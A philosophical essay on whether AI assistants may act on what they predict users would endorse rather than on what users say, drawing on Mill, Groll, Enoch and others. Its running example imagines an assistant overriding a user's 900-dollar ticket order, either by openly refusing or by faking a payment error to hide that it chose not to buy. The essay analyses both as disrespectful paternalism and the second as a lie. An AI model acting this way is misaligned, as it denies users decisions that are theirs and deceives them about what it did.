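# Paternalism when AI acts on what it predicts users would endorse instead of what they say

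## What it means to act on predicted endorsement

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs a way to determine what that person wants. It can follow what the person says, or it can act on a prediction of what they would approve of after thinking calmly with the facts. Usually both lead to the same act. When they differ and the system follows its prediction, critics object that it treats the user paternalistically, roughly as a parent treats a child, and fails to respect the user's autonomy, their right to run their own life. Defenders answer that the system serves what the person really wants, and that carrying out an order the person will soon regret shows them little respect.

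Philosophers have argued about when one person may interfere with another for that person's own good at least since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and much of what they said carries over to AI assistants. But an AI assistant is in a different position from a person, because it may hold years of records about its user and may be able to spend the user's money within seconds of an order.

### What people say, what they do and what they would approve of

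An *expressed choice* is what a person says, orders or selects now. A *stated preference* is the person's own description of what they like, for example in a survey answer or in general instructions to an assistant. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what the person has done. A *predicted endorsement* is a system's estimate of what the person would approve of after informed, calm reflection. Nobody can observe that approval directly, so the system has to estimate it from the person's words and behaviour and from what it knows about people in general, and flaws in that evidence can carry over into the estimate.

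An *override* is an act against an expressed choice because of a predicted endorsement. Advising, warning or asking again is not an override.

One reason a designer might look past what users say is that people leave things out. A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a nonrefundable ticket with a bad layover, because they didn't think to rule that out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives this example and measures how much is lost when people put their preferences into words. Its 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to choose for them. One agent received the instructions and another received the 13 choices, and each tried to match what the participant chose in 13 new pairs. The agent with the past choices matched 74% of them and the agent with the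 instructions matched 71%. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. Participants also had to pick one of the agents to decide for them, and they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

That is decent evidence that people describe themselves imperfectly, but weaker evidence for trusting predictions. Both agents mispredicted more than a quarter of the choices in a very controlled setting, and they were scored against the participants' next choice, which the participants might or might not have endorsed on reflection.

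Behaviour has a different weakness: it can be impulsive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want (2022)* models a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", who value the same post or video differently. Someone can keep scrolling without wanting to, just as they might keep eating crisps. When people use a platform more, they may be better off by system 2's standards, or system 1 may be making more of their decisions, and it is hard to tell which, even from detailed measurements of behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Consistent with this concern, the ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked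 for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

Preferences can also be flawed before anyone states them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists ignorance, addiction and steep discounting of the future among the reasons people choose what harms them. He adds a point from the economist Amartya Sen: people who have had few opportunities may come to want little because they have adjusted to what they can get. An assistant that faithfully serves such wants helps to keep those people's opportunities limited.

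*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older decision research to argue that people seldom have finished preferences, and that when they face something new, they form a preference by reflecting. If so, on some questions a system has no preference to predict yet, and asking helps the person form one, which a forecast cannot do.

### Where the proposal came from

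The idea entered thinking about AI through work on superintelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written for an institute that worked on the safe design of superintelligent machines, separates a person's *decision* from their *volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for A, but his volition is for B. Yudkowsky says a helper could advise Fred, let him look inside the boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make his mistake and learn from it.

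Yudkowsky then graded extrapolations by *distance*. Fred would accept the news about box B as soon as he heard it, so the distance is short. At medium distance, Fred would need long education and argument before he agreed, and at long distance, today's Fred would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought only short distances are safe between human friends, because people predict each other badly and like meddling too much. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to extremely powerful machines. A genie that explains why a wish is deadly, and then grants it because Fred tells it to stop talking back, has not helped Fred. The full proposal concerned the shared volition of humankind and what a superintelligence should do with it, so it does not directly license a personal assistant to act on predicted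 endorsement.

Gabriel's paper, written at the AI laboratory DeepMind, brought the question down to one person and one machine. It sets out six things with which an AI system could align:

- **Instructions.** The system does what the person tells it to do. King Midas shows the danger, since he got exactly the golden touch he asked for.
- **Expressed intentions.** The system does what the person means. Intentions can still rest on bad information or bad reasoning.
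- **Revealed preferences.** The system does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer. Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour in ordinary life says little about emergencies.
- **Informed preferences.** The system does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
- **Interest or well-being.** The system does what is objectively best for the person.
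- **Values.** The system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Predicted endorsement is closest to informed preferences, and Gabriel raises two difficulties with using those as a target for AI. First, someone has to choose how to correct people's actual preferences, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. Second, a perfectly informed and logical person may still want something self-destructive. Gabriel favours principles that combine some direction by the user with objective limits.

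Acting on a user's informed preferences differs from acting on a view of their well-being, though the two can look identical from the outside. A system might block a purchase because this user would want it blocked, which appeals to the user's own authority, or because saving is good for people, which appeals to somebody else's idea of a good life.

Engineers who build recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites, came to the idea of acting on predicted endorsement through commercial work. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how they first ranked items by clicks, found that this rewarded misleading headlines, and moved on to measures such as the time a reader stayed on a page. Those measures were also flawed, since people can spend hours on something and wish they hadn't. Critics called the alternative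 "time well spent". The paper recommends using informed judgments in hindsight, which means showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to think, and asking how happy they are with it. Some in the industry call a version of this the regret test.

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted something like that aim. Fortune (2018) reported that he was changing the goal of his product teams from relevant content to "more meaningful social interactions", which would likely reduce the time people spent on the site. WGBH (2018) reported that he also reasoned that time people spend interacting in the feed is more profitable than time they spend passively consuming. The company's guess about what its users would value on reflection therefore also served its financial interest. Three years later, according to Stray and colleagues, no information about the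 results for users was public.

The rules for chatbots have since adopted the language of reflection. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals, and accepts reliance on the AI that a person "would endorse on reflection". It also warns against paternalism and against too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), let context or a user's history override as many rules as possible, expressly to avoid paternalism. Inference from history there loosens the company's defaults in the user's favour. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), by contrast, names paternalism as a risk of the system it presents, which infers people's motivations from their observed behaviour and generates actions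 from the result. One remedy it suggests is to let users edit what the system proposes.

### When help becomes paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, offers three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when the act or omission

1. interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
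2. happens without the other's consent, and
3. happens only because the first party believes it will be good for the other.

People who don't know what is being done to them haven't consented to it, even if they don't object. The condition about interference is the hardest to pin down. Threats, lies and withholding information that someone has a right to are clear cases. But a father who distrusts one child with money might leave that child's share to a sibling, to be spent in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin doubts that the father has interfered with anything. For assistants, it helps to read the condition a little more widely, so that it covers replacing someone's judgment with one's own on a matter that is theirs to decide, even when nothing physically stops them.

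*Soft paternalism* interferes only when a choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary, while *hard paternalism* interferes even when it is. Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him anyway. Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A seat-belt law corrects the means of a person who values safety but forgets to buckle up. A helmet law overrules the ends of a rider who prefers the wind in their hair. Those who want AI to act on predicted endorsement generally mean to correct only means, and much of the argument is about whether they can keep to that.

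### Ana's tickets

Ana has an AI assistant that can pay with her card. At midnight she orders it to spend 900 dollars on concert tickets. From her past behaviour, the assistant predicts that she will probably wish it had not. It could respond in five ways:

1. **Comply.** It buys the tickets.
2. **Comply and voice a concern.** It buys them and tells her that she may regret it.
3. **Delay and ask.** It holds the order and asks whether she is sure.
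4. **Refuse openly.** It tells her that it will not buy them.
5. **Fail and conceal.** It does not buy them and hides the fact that it chose not to, for instance by reporting that the payment failed.

The assistant overrides Ana if it openly refuses to buy the tickets, or if it fails to buy them and hides this. If it voices a concern but buys them anyway, it is only giving advice. Delaying to ask her is not an override either, provided that her answer decides the matter and the tickets are still on sale when she gives it. If they sell out while the assistant waits, or if it keeps asking until she gives up, asking has the same effect as refusing.

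Dworkin's conditions for paternalism apply more clearly to concealment than to open refusal. Concealment meets all of them, because it deceives Ana without her consent and for her own good. It also keeps her from buying the tickets herself, since she doesn't know that anyone has decided against them. Whether an open refusal meets the conditions is more arguable. Ana can still go to the ticket site on her own, and one might compare her to the child in the inheritance case, who had no claim to begin with. The comparison seems weak for an assistant whose whole job is to act on her orders, though it gets stronger the easier it is for her to manage without the assistant. If the assistant refuses because her bank has capped the card, the refusal isn't paternalistic, since her good is not the reason. Anthropic's document draws a similar line, under which Claude may voice concerns but should respect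 a user's decisions about their own life. When it declines a task, it should say so and never pass off a deliberately poor effort as its best.

Overriding Ana's order is soft paternalism if she misread the price or is too drunk to follow what she is doing. It is hard paternalism if she is sober and knows the price, even if the assistant is right that she will regret the order. People often regret informed, voluntary choices, so a forecast of regret does not by itself show that the choice was defective.

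It is also unclear whose regret, or rather which Ana's, the forecast concerns. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* defines reflective endorsement formally as

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T).$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at a chosen later time $T$, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how far the person, judging by those preferences, supports what happened. The paper notes that the result depends on the choice of $T$. Ana may be sorry at breakfast, delighted on the night of the concert and sorry again when the card bill arrives. She may not be reflecting calmly and with full information at any of those moments, though predicted endorsement is supposed to track what she would think if she were.

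The assistant makes a *paternalistic error* if it overrides a choice that Ana would have stood by, and a *deferential error* if it carries out a choice that she would have rejected on reflection.

The case changes if Ana told the assistant some weeks earlier, during the day, to stop purchases like this one. A refusal at midnight still goes against what she says now, but it no longer rests on a prediction alone, because she gave *prior consent*, meaning actual permission before the event. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this difference. It contrasts "consented guidance", where users authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals for them. It is still an open question why Ana's earlier instruction should override the one she gives now.

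Without that earlier instruction, would a refusal wrong Ana even if the prediction were right, simply because the decision was hers? Could *hypothetical consent*, which she never gave but would have given under the right conditions, justify the refusal, or would that take actual consent, either *prior consent* or *subsequent consent*, her approval afterwards? An assistant with millions of users also has to consider *liberal neutrality*, the principle that those with power over others should not act on a contested view of what makes a life good, and plenty of people would say that concerts are what the money is for. It also matters which error is worse, and by how much. Judging when, if ever, a prediction about Ana may outweigh what she says also requires knowing how well anyone predicts another person's considered wishes, how people react when a system decides for them, and how often deployed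 assistants already do so.

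## Whether an override is disrespectful even when the prediction is right

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Ana will be sorry if it buys the tickets and glad within a few days if it refuses. Someone who objects to overrides only because predictions can be wrong has no objection to this one. Other critics think the refusal still wrongs her, because the decision was hers to make.

### Mill's two arguments

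Mill held in *On Liberty* that a competent adult's own good is never a sufficient reason for using power over them against their will. He argues that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere have to rely on general assumptions and will often get it wrong. He also argues that people develop judgment and character by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Mill admits that someone might be steered onto a good path and kept out of harm's way without choosing anything, but he asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

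An accurate predictor weakens the argument from knowledge. Mill was thinking of neighbours and legislators, who knew little about the person concerned, but an assistant with years of Ana's purchases and messages has much more information about her. The argument from choosing remains about as strong as before, because Ana gets no practice at handling money when an assistant handles it for her, however well it does so.

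But the argument from choosing has a weakness, because Mill values choosing for the good it does people, and a good enough predictor could count that good too. It might calculate that Ana already makes plenty of choices, that one more bad purchase would teach her nothing, and that a refusal would leave her better off even counting the value of deciding for herself. If choosing matters only because it is good for her, a system can weigh it against 900 dollars. Anyone who thinks the refusal still wrongs Ana needs a reason that doesn't depend on what is good for her.

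### Whose decision it is

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, offers such a reason. His main case is Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation and its small risks, and he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor must not operate. He then imagines that the doctor still doesn't operate, and still gives Bob's wish as her reason, but only because she weighed his wish with everything else that bears on his good and found that it tipped the balance. If she tells Bob she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it, he could fairly reply that it wasn't her decision to make.

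In Groll's terms, the doctor treated Bob's will as *substantially decisive*, the weightiest consideration about what was good for him. She should have treated it as *structurally decisive*, which means that it settled the matter and made the question of his good irrelevant to what she did. Weighing a patient's wishes against other considerations is appropriate for Carl, who refuses the same tube but is too confused to grasp the risks and benefits. Someone else has to decide for Carl, and his wishes count as part of his good, perhaps the largest part.

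Groll explains the difference by comparing orders with testimony. If you tell me something is true, your word gives me less reason to believe it as the evidence against it grows. An order can keep its force even when I know that following it will do no good. This is the best answer to the argument that an accurate prediction justifies an override. A system that already knew Ana well could reasonably ignore her order if it were only evidence of what is good for her. But if her order settles what happens to her money, a better forecast does not reduce its authority.

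Suppose the assistant does buy the tickets, but only because it predicts that Ana will approve of the purchase. It has done what she said, but on Groll's view it may still have failed to respect her, as Bob's doctor did. One reason to care about this is that Ana gets what she asks for only as long as the assistant predicts she will approve. Many people will still doubt that it matters, since she gets the tickets either way.

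Groll doesn't think every decision of this kind is wrong. He imagines an employer, Eleanor, who bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria for her employees' own good, although they all oppose the ban. Another employer, Zella, introduces the same ban because her employees petition for it and persuade her that it would be good for them, though she doesn't think she needs their permission. Groll finds Eleanor's ban objectionable and Zella's fine. In his view, Eleanor denies her employees the last word partly because she expects them to use their judgment badly, and Zella doesn't expect this. An assistant that screens every order for likely regret resembles Eleanor, even when it lets an order through, because the screening is meant to catch bad judgment.

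### Whether the forecast itself is an insult

Other philosophers also locate the wrong in what the paternalist thinks of the other person. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* sets out two influential versions, from Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong. For Shiffrin, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for someone else's, on the assumption that it is better, in matters that are properly that person's to control. Paternalism in this sense requires neither force nor disagreement about goals. On her view, hiding a smoker's cigarettes without permission is paternalistic even if the smoker has said they want to quit, because it shows distrust of their will. This is a problem for the defence that an assistant corrects only people's means. Even if Ana and her assistant agreed completely that she should be saving, the refusal would still take the management of her own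 affairs out of her hands.

On Quong's definition, a paternalist tries to advance someone's interests or values because of a negative judgment about that person's ability to do so, for instance a low opinion of their reasoning, willpower or control over their emotions. Judging that someone blamelessly lacks information doesn't count. Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because it gives the person an inferior status, as if an adult couldn't, at least for the moment, pursue their own good. So on his view it matters why the assistant expects Ana to be sorry. Expecting regret because a friend has already secretly bought her a ticket involves no negative judgment of her, but expecting it because she can't control herself after midnight does.

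Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong With Paternalism*, argues that the forecast alone doesn't insult Ana. Holding a belief about someone's likely mistakes isn't wrong if the belief is true and the evidence supports it, though acting on it can be. Ana's sister may hold the same belief, and so may Ana.

Enoch uses an example from Quong. A friend asks to borrow £50, and you are sure he will spend it on heroin. The money is yours, so you may refuse because you need it, or even because you don't want to contribute to a heroin habit. But according to Enoch, your friend's autonomy gives you a reason not to refuse *on the ground that he will misuse it*. Joseph Raz calls this kind of reason, a reason not to act on some other reason, an *exclusionary reason*. In Raz's example, Ann is exhausted after a long day and so has a reason not to act on her own assessment of a deal, however sound it seems to her.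 Similarly, your friend's autonomy rules out the thought that he will harm himself as a ground for refusing, rather than outweighing it.

On this view, the assistant may predict that Ana will regret her order and tell her so, but it may not refuse the order for that reason. This is convenient for designers, because an assistant that formed no expectations about its user would be useless. Making the prediction could still be wrong if collecting the evidence for it invades her privacy.

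It still seems odd that anyone should have to set aside a well-founded belief when deciding what to do. Groll admits that he can't explain why one shouldn't intervene when one is justified in thinking that a capable person is about to choose badly. He calls this a hard question and says that answering it would take an account of what makes autonomy valuable. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, tries to supply part of the answer. People can misuse their ability to reason about their own lives, and respect for that ability would mean little if it lapsed whenever they did. Cholbi compares the respectful person to a judge who has to disregard hearsay, even though it may well be accurate. Evidence that someone falls below a minimum of competence does count, but above that minimum, evidence of poor reasoning doesn't justify taking over.

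Cholbi also ranks paternalistic acts by which of a person's abilities they interfere with. In his example, one person tries to keep another from drinking. She could suppress all knowledge of alcohol, so that he never considers it; lie about its dangers, so that he weighs it wrongly; or, if he has already decided not to drink, deceive him about an invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks suppression is the worst, because it shapes which goals the man can have at all, and the deception about the invitation is the least bad, because it leaves his goals alone. In Ana's case, the assistant could hide the concert announcement from her, exaggerate the cost of going, or block the payment. By Cholbi's ranking, hiding the announcement is the most paternalistic, though Ana would be least likely to notice it, and it isn't an override, because she never gives an order. Apart from this ranking, blocking the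 payment by faking an error would also wrong her because it is a lie.

### How much a person's say can rule out

Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, objects that exclusion is too blunt. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson about Tom, a young man who suffers a minor disappointment and wants to kill himself. Tom isn't mentally ill or incompetent, he has rejected his friends' appeals, and he knows that he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks that stopping him is justified, and most readers will probably agree. But if Tom's autonomy excludes his own good as a reason to act, nobody may stop him for his own sake. If his good counts again when enough is at stake, then people are weighing it against his autonomy, and the idea of exclusion adds nothing. Van Oosterum considers several ways to decide when exclusion stops applying, such as a threshold of suffering, and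 finds them all arbitrary. He prefers to treat autonomy and well-being as ordinary reasons and weigh them against each other.

The objection seriously weakens the theory of exclusion, but it weakens the complaint about Ana's tickets much less. If respect for her say is one consideration among others, it still counts against every override, accurate or not, and the override has to do enough good to outweigh it. Saving a life may well be enough, but sparing someone an annoying card bill probably isn't. Accuracy matters again on this view, because a doubtful benefit counts for less than a sure one, but it can't justify an override alone. Tom himself accepts the forecast that he will change his mind, and the reason for stopping him is that he would lose everything and couldn't get it back.

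### Whether regret shows that a choice was not voluntary

Soft paternalists reply that respect protects only choices that are really the person's own. Mill thought that seizing the man at the unsafe bridge doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. One could say the same of Ana, who doesn't want to wake up sorry and 900 dollars poorer. Grill (2010) answers in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* that the man may still want to cross even though he doesn't want to fall. People often want a thing without wanting its consequences, even those they foresee, as Ana wants the concert but not the bill.

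Joel Feinberg, the legal philosopher who did most to develop soft paternalism, gave a fuller test. As Grill sets it out, a choice is perfectly voluntary when the person is competent, nobody coerces or subtly manipulates them, they aren't ignorant or mistaken, and nothing such as excitement, strong emotion or time pressure distorts their thinking. Hardly any choice meets all these conditions, so Feinberg asked only whether a choice was "voluntary enough". He insisted that a choice isn't involuntary just because it is unwise. Otherwise, the test would protect only choices the paternalist already approves of.

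Ana is competent and knows the price, and nobody is pushing her. But she is excited and the tickets may sell out, so her choice is imperfectly voluntary, as many purchases are. Feinberg's conditions concern how someone makes a choice, not how they see it later, so a forecast of regret doesn't by itself show that the choice was involuntary. Ana might regret the purchase because the band plays badly or because she loses her job the following month. She might also be drunk when she orders and never regret it.

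The forecast could still be useful as a sign of a mistake. If most of the purchases Ana regrets are ones where she misread the price, a prediction of regret is a good reason to check whether she has read it correctly this time. The assistant can quickly warn her and ask, which nobody could do for the man at the bridge. In a case like hers, soft paternalism supports the warning and the question, but it doesn't justify refusing once she has answered, sober and informed.

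Grill thinks this gives voluntariness too much importance. In his version of the bridge, a calm, attentive and well-informed person makes one small error in judging whether the bridge will hold. Her choice passes Feinberg's test about as well as any human choice could, and she is about to die. Grill concludes that we should stop her, and that a principle which forbids it is wrong. Begon reports Arneson's complaint that soft paternalists put enormous moral weight on the line between a choice that is just voluntary enough and one that just isn't. Arneson adds that some people value being impulsive. If Ana likes being someone who buys concert tickets at midnight, an assistant that filters out her impulses removes something she cares about.

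Prejudice can also affect which choices people count as voluntary enough to respect. Begon warns that people may set the standard in a way that preserves their existing distrust of certain groups. An assistant that associated low income with regret might treat a poor user's order as insufficiently voluntary but carry out the same order for a rich user.

*The Duty Against Paternalism* (2003), a Princeton dissertation, rejects the soft paternalist's starting point, that defective choices need no protection. It argues that liberals should care about freedom rather than autonomy, since children and even animals can be free although they can't reason like competent adults. On this view, interfering with anyone's freedom for their own good requires their consent, though they may give it later. Even a drunk Ana therefore has a complaint if the assistant refuses her and she never comes to accept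 the refusal.

Defenders of predicted endorsement can also reply that they appeal to the person's own standards. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* discusses Mr. R., a rider paralysed from the neck down in an accident. He is competent and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse can appeal to Mr. R.'s own long-held values, unlike a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. Ben-Moshe calls the intern's position *internal paternalism* and thinks it is easier to justify. It is still paternalism, because it replaces the judgment the patient makes now with one he would make under better conditions.

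Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the authority of that better judgment by thinking it through. If Ana could, the assistant can explain the case to her and let her think about it. It becomes harder to believe that the standard was ever hers if no amount of thinking would lead her to accept it.

### Preferences that injustice has shaped

The case for overriding people is stronger when their wishes come from bad treatment. Philosophers call wishes that people have adjusted to poor options, like those Gabriel described, *adaptive preferences*. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a young woman in a very conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She chooses to do the same. Enoch argues that her choice isn't autonomous, because an order that violates her rights shaped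 her preference, and that anyone who defers to it is deferring largely to her oppressors. His argument applies only when the injustice is against the person who holds the preference and shapes it in the right way.

Bengtson and Pedersen (2023), in *Affirmative Action, Paternalism, and Respect*, apply the idea to a woman who grew up among male leaders and wants a senior job only if she would have got it without a gender quota. If unjust norms gave her that preference, a quota introduced for her benefit doesn't stop her living by commitments that are truly hers. But it still denies her the last say on a matter that concerns her, and Enoch treats having that say as a separate part of autonomy. Bengtson and Pedersen conclude that the disrespect is smaller but doesn't disappear. They also argue that it can be disrespectful not to protect someone's vital interests when one could easily do so.

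Suppose a woman tells her assistant to decline every interview for a senior post, and the assistant accepts one because it predicts that she would change her mind on reflection. Its records may show that she always declines, but they will rarely show why. She may have absorbed the view that such jobs are for men, or she may like her evenings free. Begon cautions against assuming without good grounds that the preferences of marginalised people are merely adaptive and can therefore be ignored. A system that made this assumption freely would most often override people who are already taken less seriously than they should be. The assistant could instead tell the woman why it thinks she is well qualified, then decline the interview if she still wants it to.

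### Whether refusing to help interferes with anyone

Most of the philosophers above reject the narrow reading on which interfering with someone's liberty means blocking their way. On that reading, an open refusal may not interfere with Ana's liberty, since she can still buy the tickets herself. Shiffrin gives the example of a person who won't help a friend build some shelves because it would be good for the friend to learn carpentry. She counts this as paternalistic even though it involves no coercion. Quong raised the £50 loan as an objection to Shiffrin, because the money is the lender's to control. Begon answers that the lender is trying to influence what the borrower does to his own body, which is the borrower's to control. Ana has a better case than the borrower, because the money is hers too.

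This doesn't mean that Ana can demand any service she likes. On one of the accounts Groll considers, Bob has a right to refuse surgery but no right to get it, since a doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with him. He can, however, demand that the doctor not decline purely for his own good. Similarly, a company can, without wronging Ana in this way, decide not to offer an assistant that buys tickets.

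Motives are often mixed. A company might hold back purchases both because it expects fewer refund disputes and because it thinks customers will be better off. Bengtson and Pedersen call an act paternalistic if the person's good was one of the reasons for it. Groll is more willing to call it paternalistic when that reason would have been enough on its own. Unless the company tells Ana its reasons for the refusal, she can't know whether she has this complaint.

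### Whether a machine can disrespect anyone

Shiffrin, Quong, Groll and Enoch were writing about people and governments, and they all trace what is wrong with paternalism to the reasons or opinions of whoever is acting. If an assistant has no opinion of Ana, it is not obvious that it can insult her.

Perhaps the disrespect comes from the people who built the assistant. Developers who decide that it should block orders its users will regret have made a judgment about those users, much as Eleanor did about her employees. But nobody at the company has thought about Ana in particular or formed a low opinion of her willpower. The developers may have no view about users in general, and may have kept the feature because satisfaction scores went up when they tried it. The refusal would then be hard to classify as paternalistic under Quong's definition, which requires a negative judgment of the person.

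Cholbi's account is more promising here. He compares paternalism with cruelty, which we explain by describing a cruel person's state of mind even though people can be cruel by accident or out of ignorance. He also measures the wrong by how much mistrust an act shows, which may differ from how much the actor feels. In that sense, an assistant that refuses Ana's order shows mistrust of her judgment, whatever anyone feels about her. Cholbi doesn't extend his account to machines, though, and doing so requires a further step. A person who is cruel by accident could have noticed the cruelty, but it is less clear that an act can show mistrust when no one behind it could notice.

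Groll's distinction is the easiest to apply, because one can test a procedure for it. If Ana's order stays the same, and the assistant acts differently when only the forecast of how she will later feel about it changes, then her order was just one input and didn't settle the matter. The test doesn't require deciding whether the assistant has a mind. Some will call the result disrespect and others just a bad arrangement, but people chose that arrangement, and Ana can complain to them.

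## Whether consent a person would have given can justify an override

Someone who wants the assistant to act on its forecast can reply that if Ana thought it over the next afternoon with her bank statement, she would agree that the assistant was right to keep the money in her account. On Gerald Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if it is done without the other person's consent. So if the consent Ana would have given counts as much as actual consent, the refusal is more than excusable, because it was not paternalistic at all.

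People often justify acting without someone's consent by saying that the person would have given it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need consent to give one. She can't consent, but she surely would if she were awake, and that may be enough to let the doctors go ahead. Political philosophers have used the same idea to argue that a state may rule people who never agreed to its authority because they would have agreed if they had been rational.

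### Two objections to hypothetical consent

Consent changes what other people may do. Taking your bicycle would be theft, but your permission makes it a loan. It is hard to see how the fact that you would have said yes could do the same, since you never gave permission. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (a different person from Gerald Dworkin) raised this objection to John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions. Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a pale form of an actual one. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to trying to quench your thirst with water that would have been there, or claiming a medal because you would have won.

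Other critics say that hypothetical consent is idle. The patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to go on living, fears death and cares about people and projects she would otherwise lose. Those already look like good reasons to treat her, and a doctor could act on them without thinking about consent. Enoch puts this into five steps and calls it the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs:

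1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

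The Transitivity Argument threatens the main defence of acting on predicted endorsement, which was that the assistant appeals to Ana's own authority rather than to somebody else's idea of a good life. Suppose she would agree to the refusal because she needs the 900 dollars for rent. If the argument is sound, her need to pay the rent is what justifies the refusal, and the assistant is acting for her good against her will. Her imagined agreement could still be evidence that the refusal is good for her, but that doesn't settle whose decision it was.

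### Why the same consent can have different grounds

Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows, because a property can explain an effect even if it depends on a deeper property. He uses solubility as an analogy. Substances can be soluble in water because of quite different physical structures. Suppose that a soluble substance has some effect on an organism, and that any other soluble substance would have had the same effect. Then the best explanation of the effect is that the substance is soluble, even though it is soluble only because of its structure.

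Consent might work in the same way. The unconscious patient could have agreed to treatment out of fear of death, love of life, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If doctors may treat her whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, and may not treat her when she would have refused, then her agreement is what matters. Actual consent is similar, since people consent for reasons that others usually don't need to know.

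Whether this reply works depends on the conditions under which we imagine the person choosing. Enoch thinks it may work for conditions like "if she had been conscious" or "if he had known about the bridge". He thinks it is less likely to work for "if he had been rational", because asking what a rational person would consent to may already be asking what there is good reason to do. He adds that this problem may disappear if rationality only means taking suitable means to one's own ends. Predicted endorsement rests on informed, calm reflection, which sounds like the safer kind of condition. But a designer who adds that the user must also be sensible about money is asking what Ana ought to agree to, not what she would agree to.

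So far Enoch has shown only that hypothetical consent could matter. To find out when it does, he suggests asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent serves the same purpose. For example, someone who defines red things as those that look red may change the definition to things that would look red in good light, because red things can look grey in the dark. Whether that change is legitimate depends on why they tied colour to appearance in the first place. But hypothetical water can't help a thirsty person, because only actual water quenches thirst.

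### What the patient identifies with

Enoch varies the emergency to work out what consent is for. In his second case, the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments rule out the transfusion. Like the first patient, she can neither consent nor refuse, and we can suppose that survival would be just as good for her. Yet treating her is plainly morally different from treating the first patient, and the natural way to describe the difference is that she would have refused.

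Enoch then adds the Anxious Patient, who would also refuse treatment, but because needles terrify him. Enoch thinks it is fine to treat this patient if he is unconscious, but is much less comfortable about treating the unconscious Christian Scientist. He thinks the difference remains when both patients are awake and refusing, though he isn't sure whether doctors may treat either of them then.

Enoch rejects two other explanations of why the cases differ before he gives his own. One is that the Anxious Patient would consent if he were rational. But we can stipulate that the Christian Scientist would give up her religion if she were rational, and the two cases still feel different. The other is that the Anxious Patient will be glad afterwards. But the Christian Scientist might be glad too, if her religion forbids accepting a transfusion without teaching that it is bad to have had one.

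Enoch concludes that the two cases differ in depth. The Anxious Patient probably sees his fear as something that happens to him, and wishes he didn't have it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse treatment and also wants to be someone who refuses it. Following Harry Frankfurt, Enoch calls desires about one's own desires *higher-order desires*. When these agree with a person's other desires, he takes it as a sign that a commitment is close to the core of who the person is. Treating the Christian Scientist against such a commitment is "an assault on the self" in a way that treating the Anxious Patient isn't.

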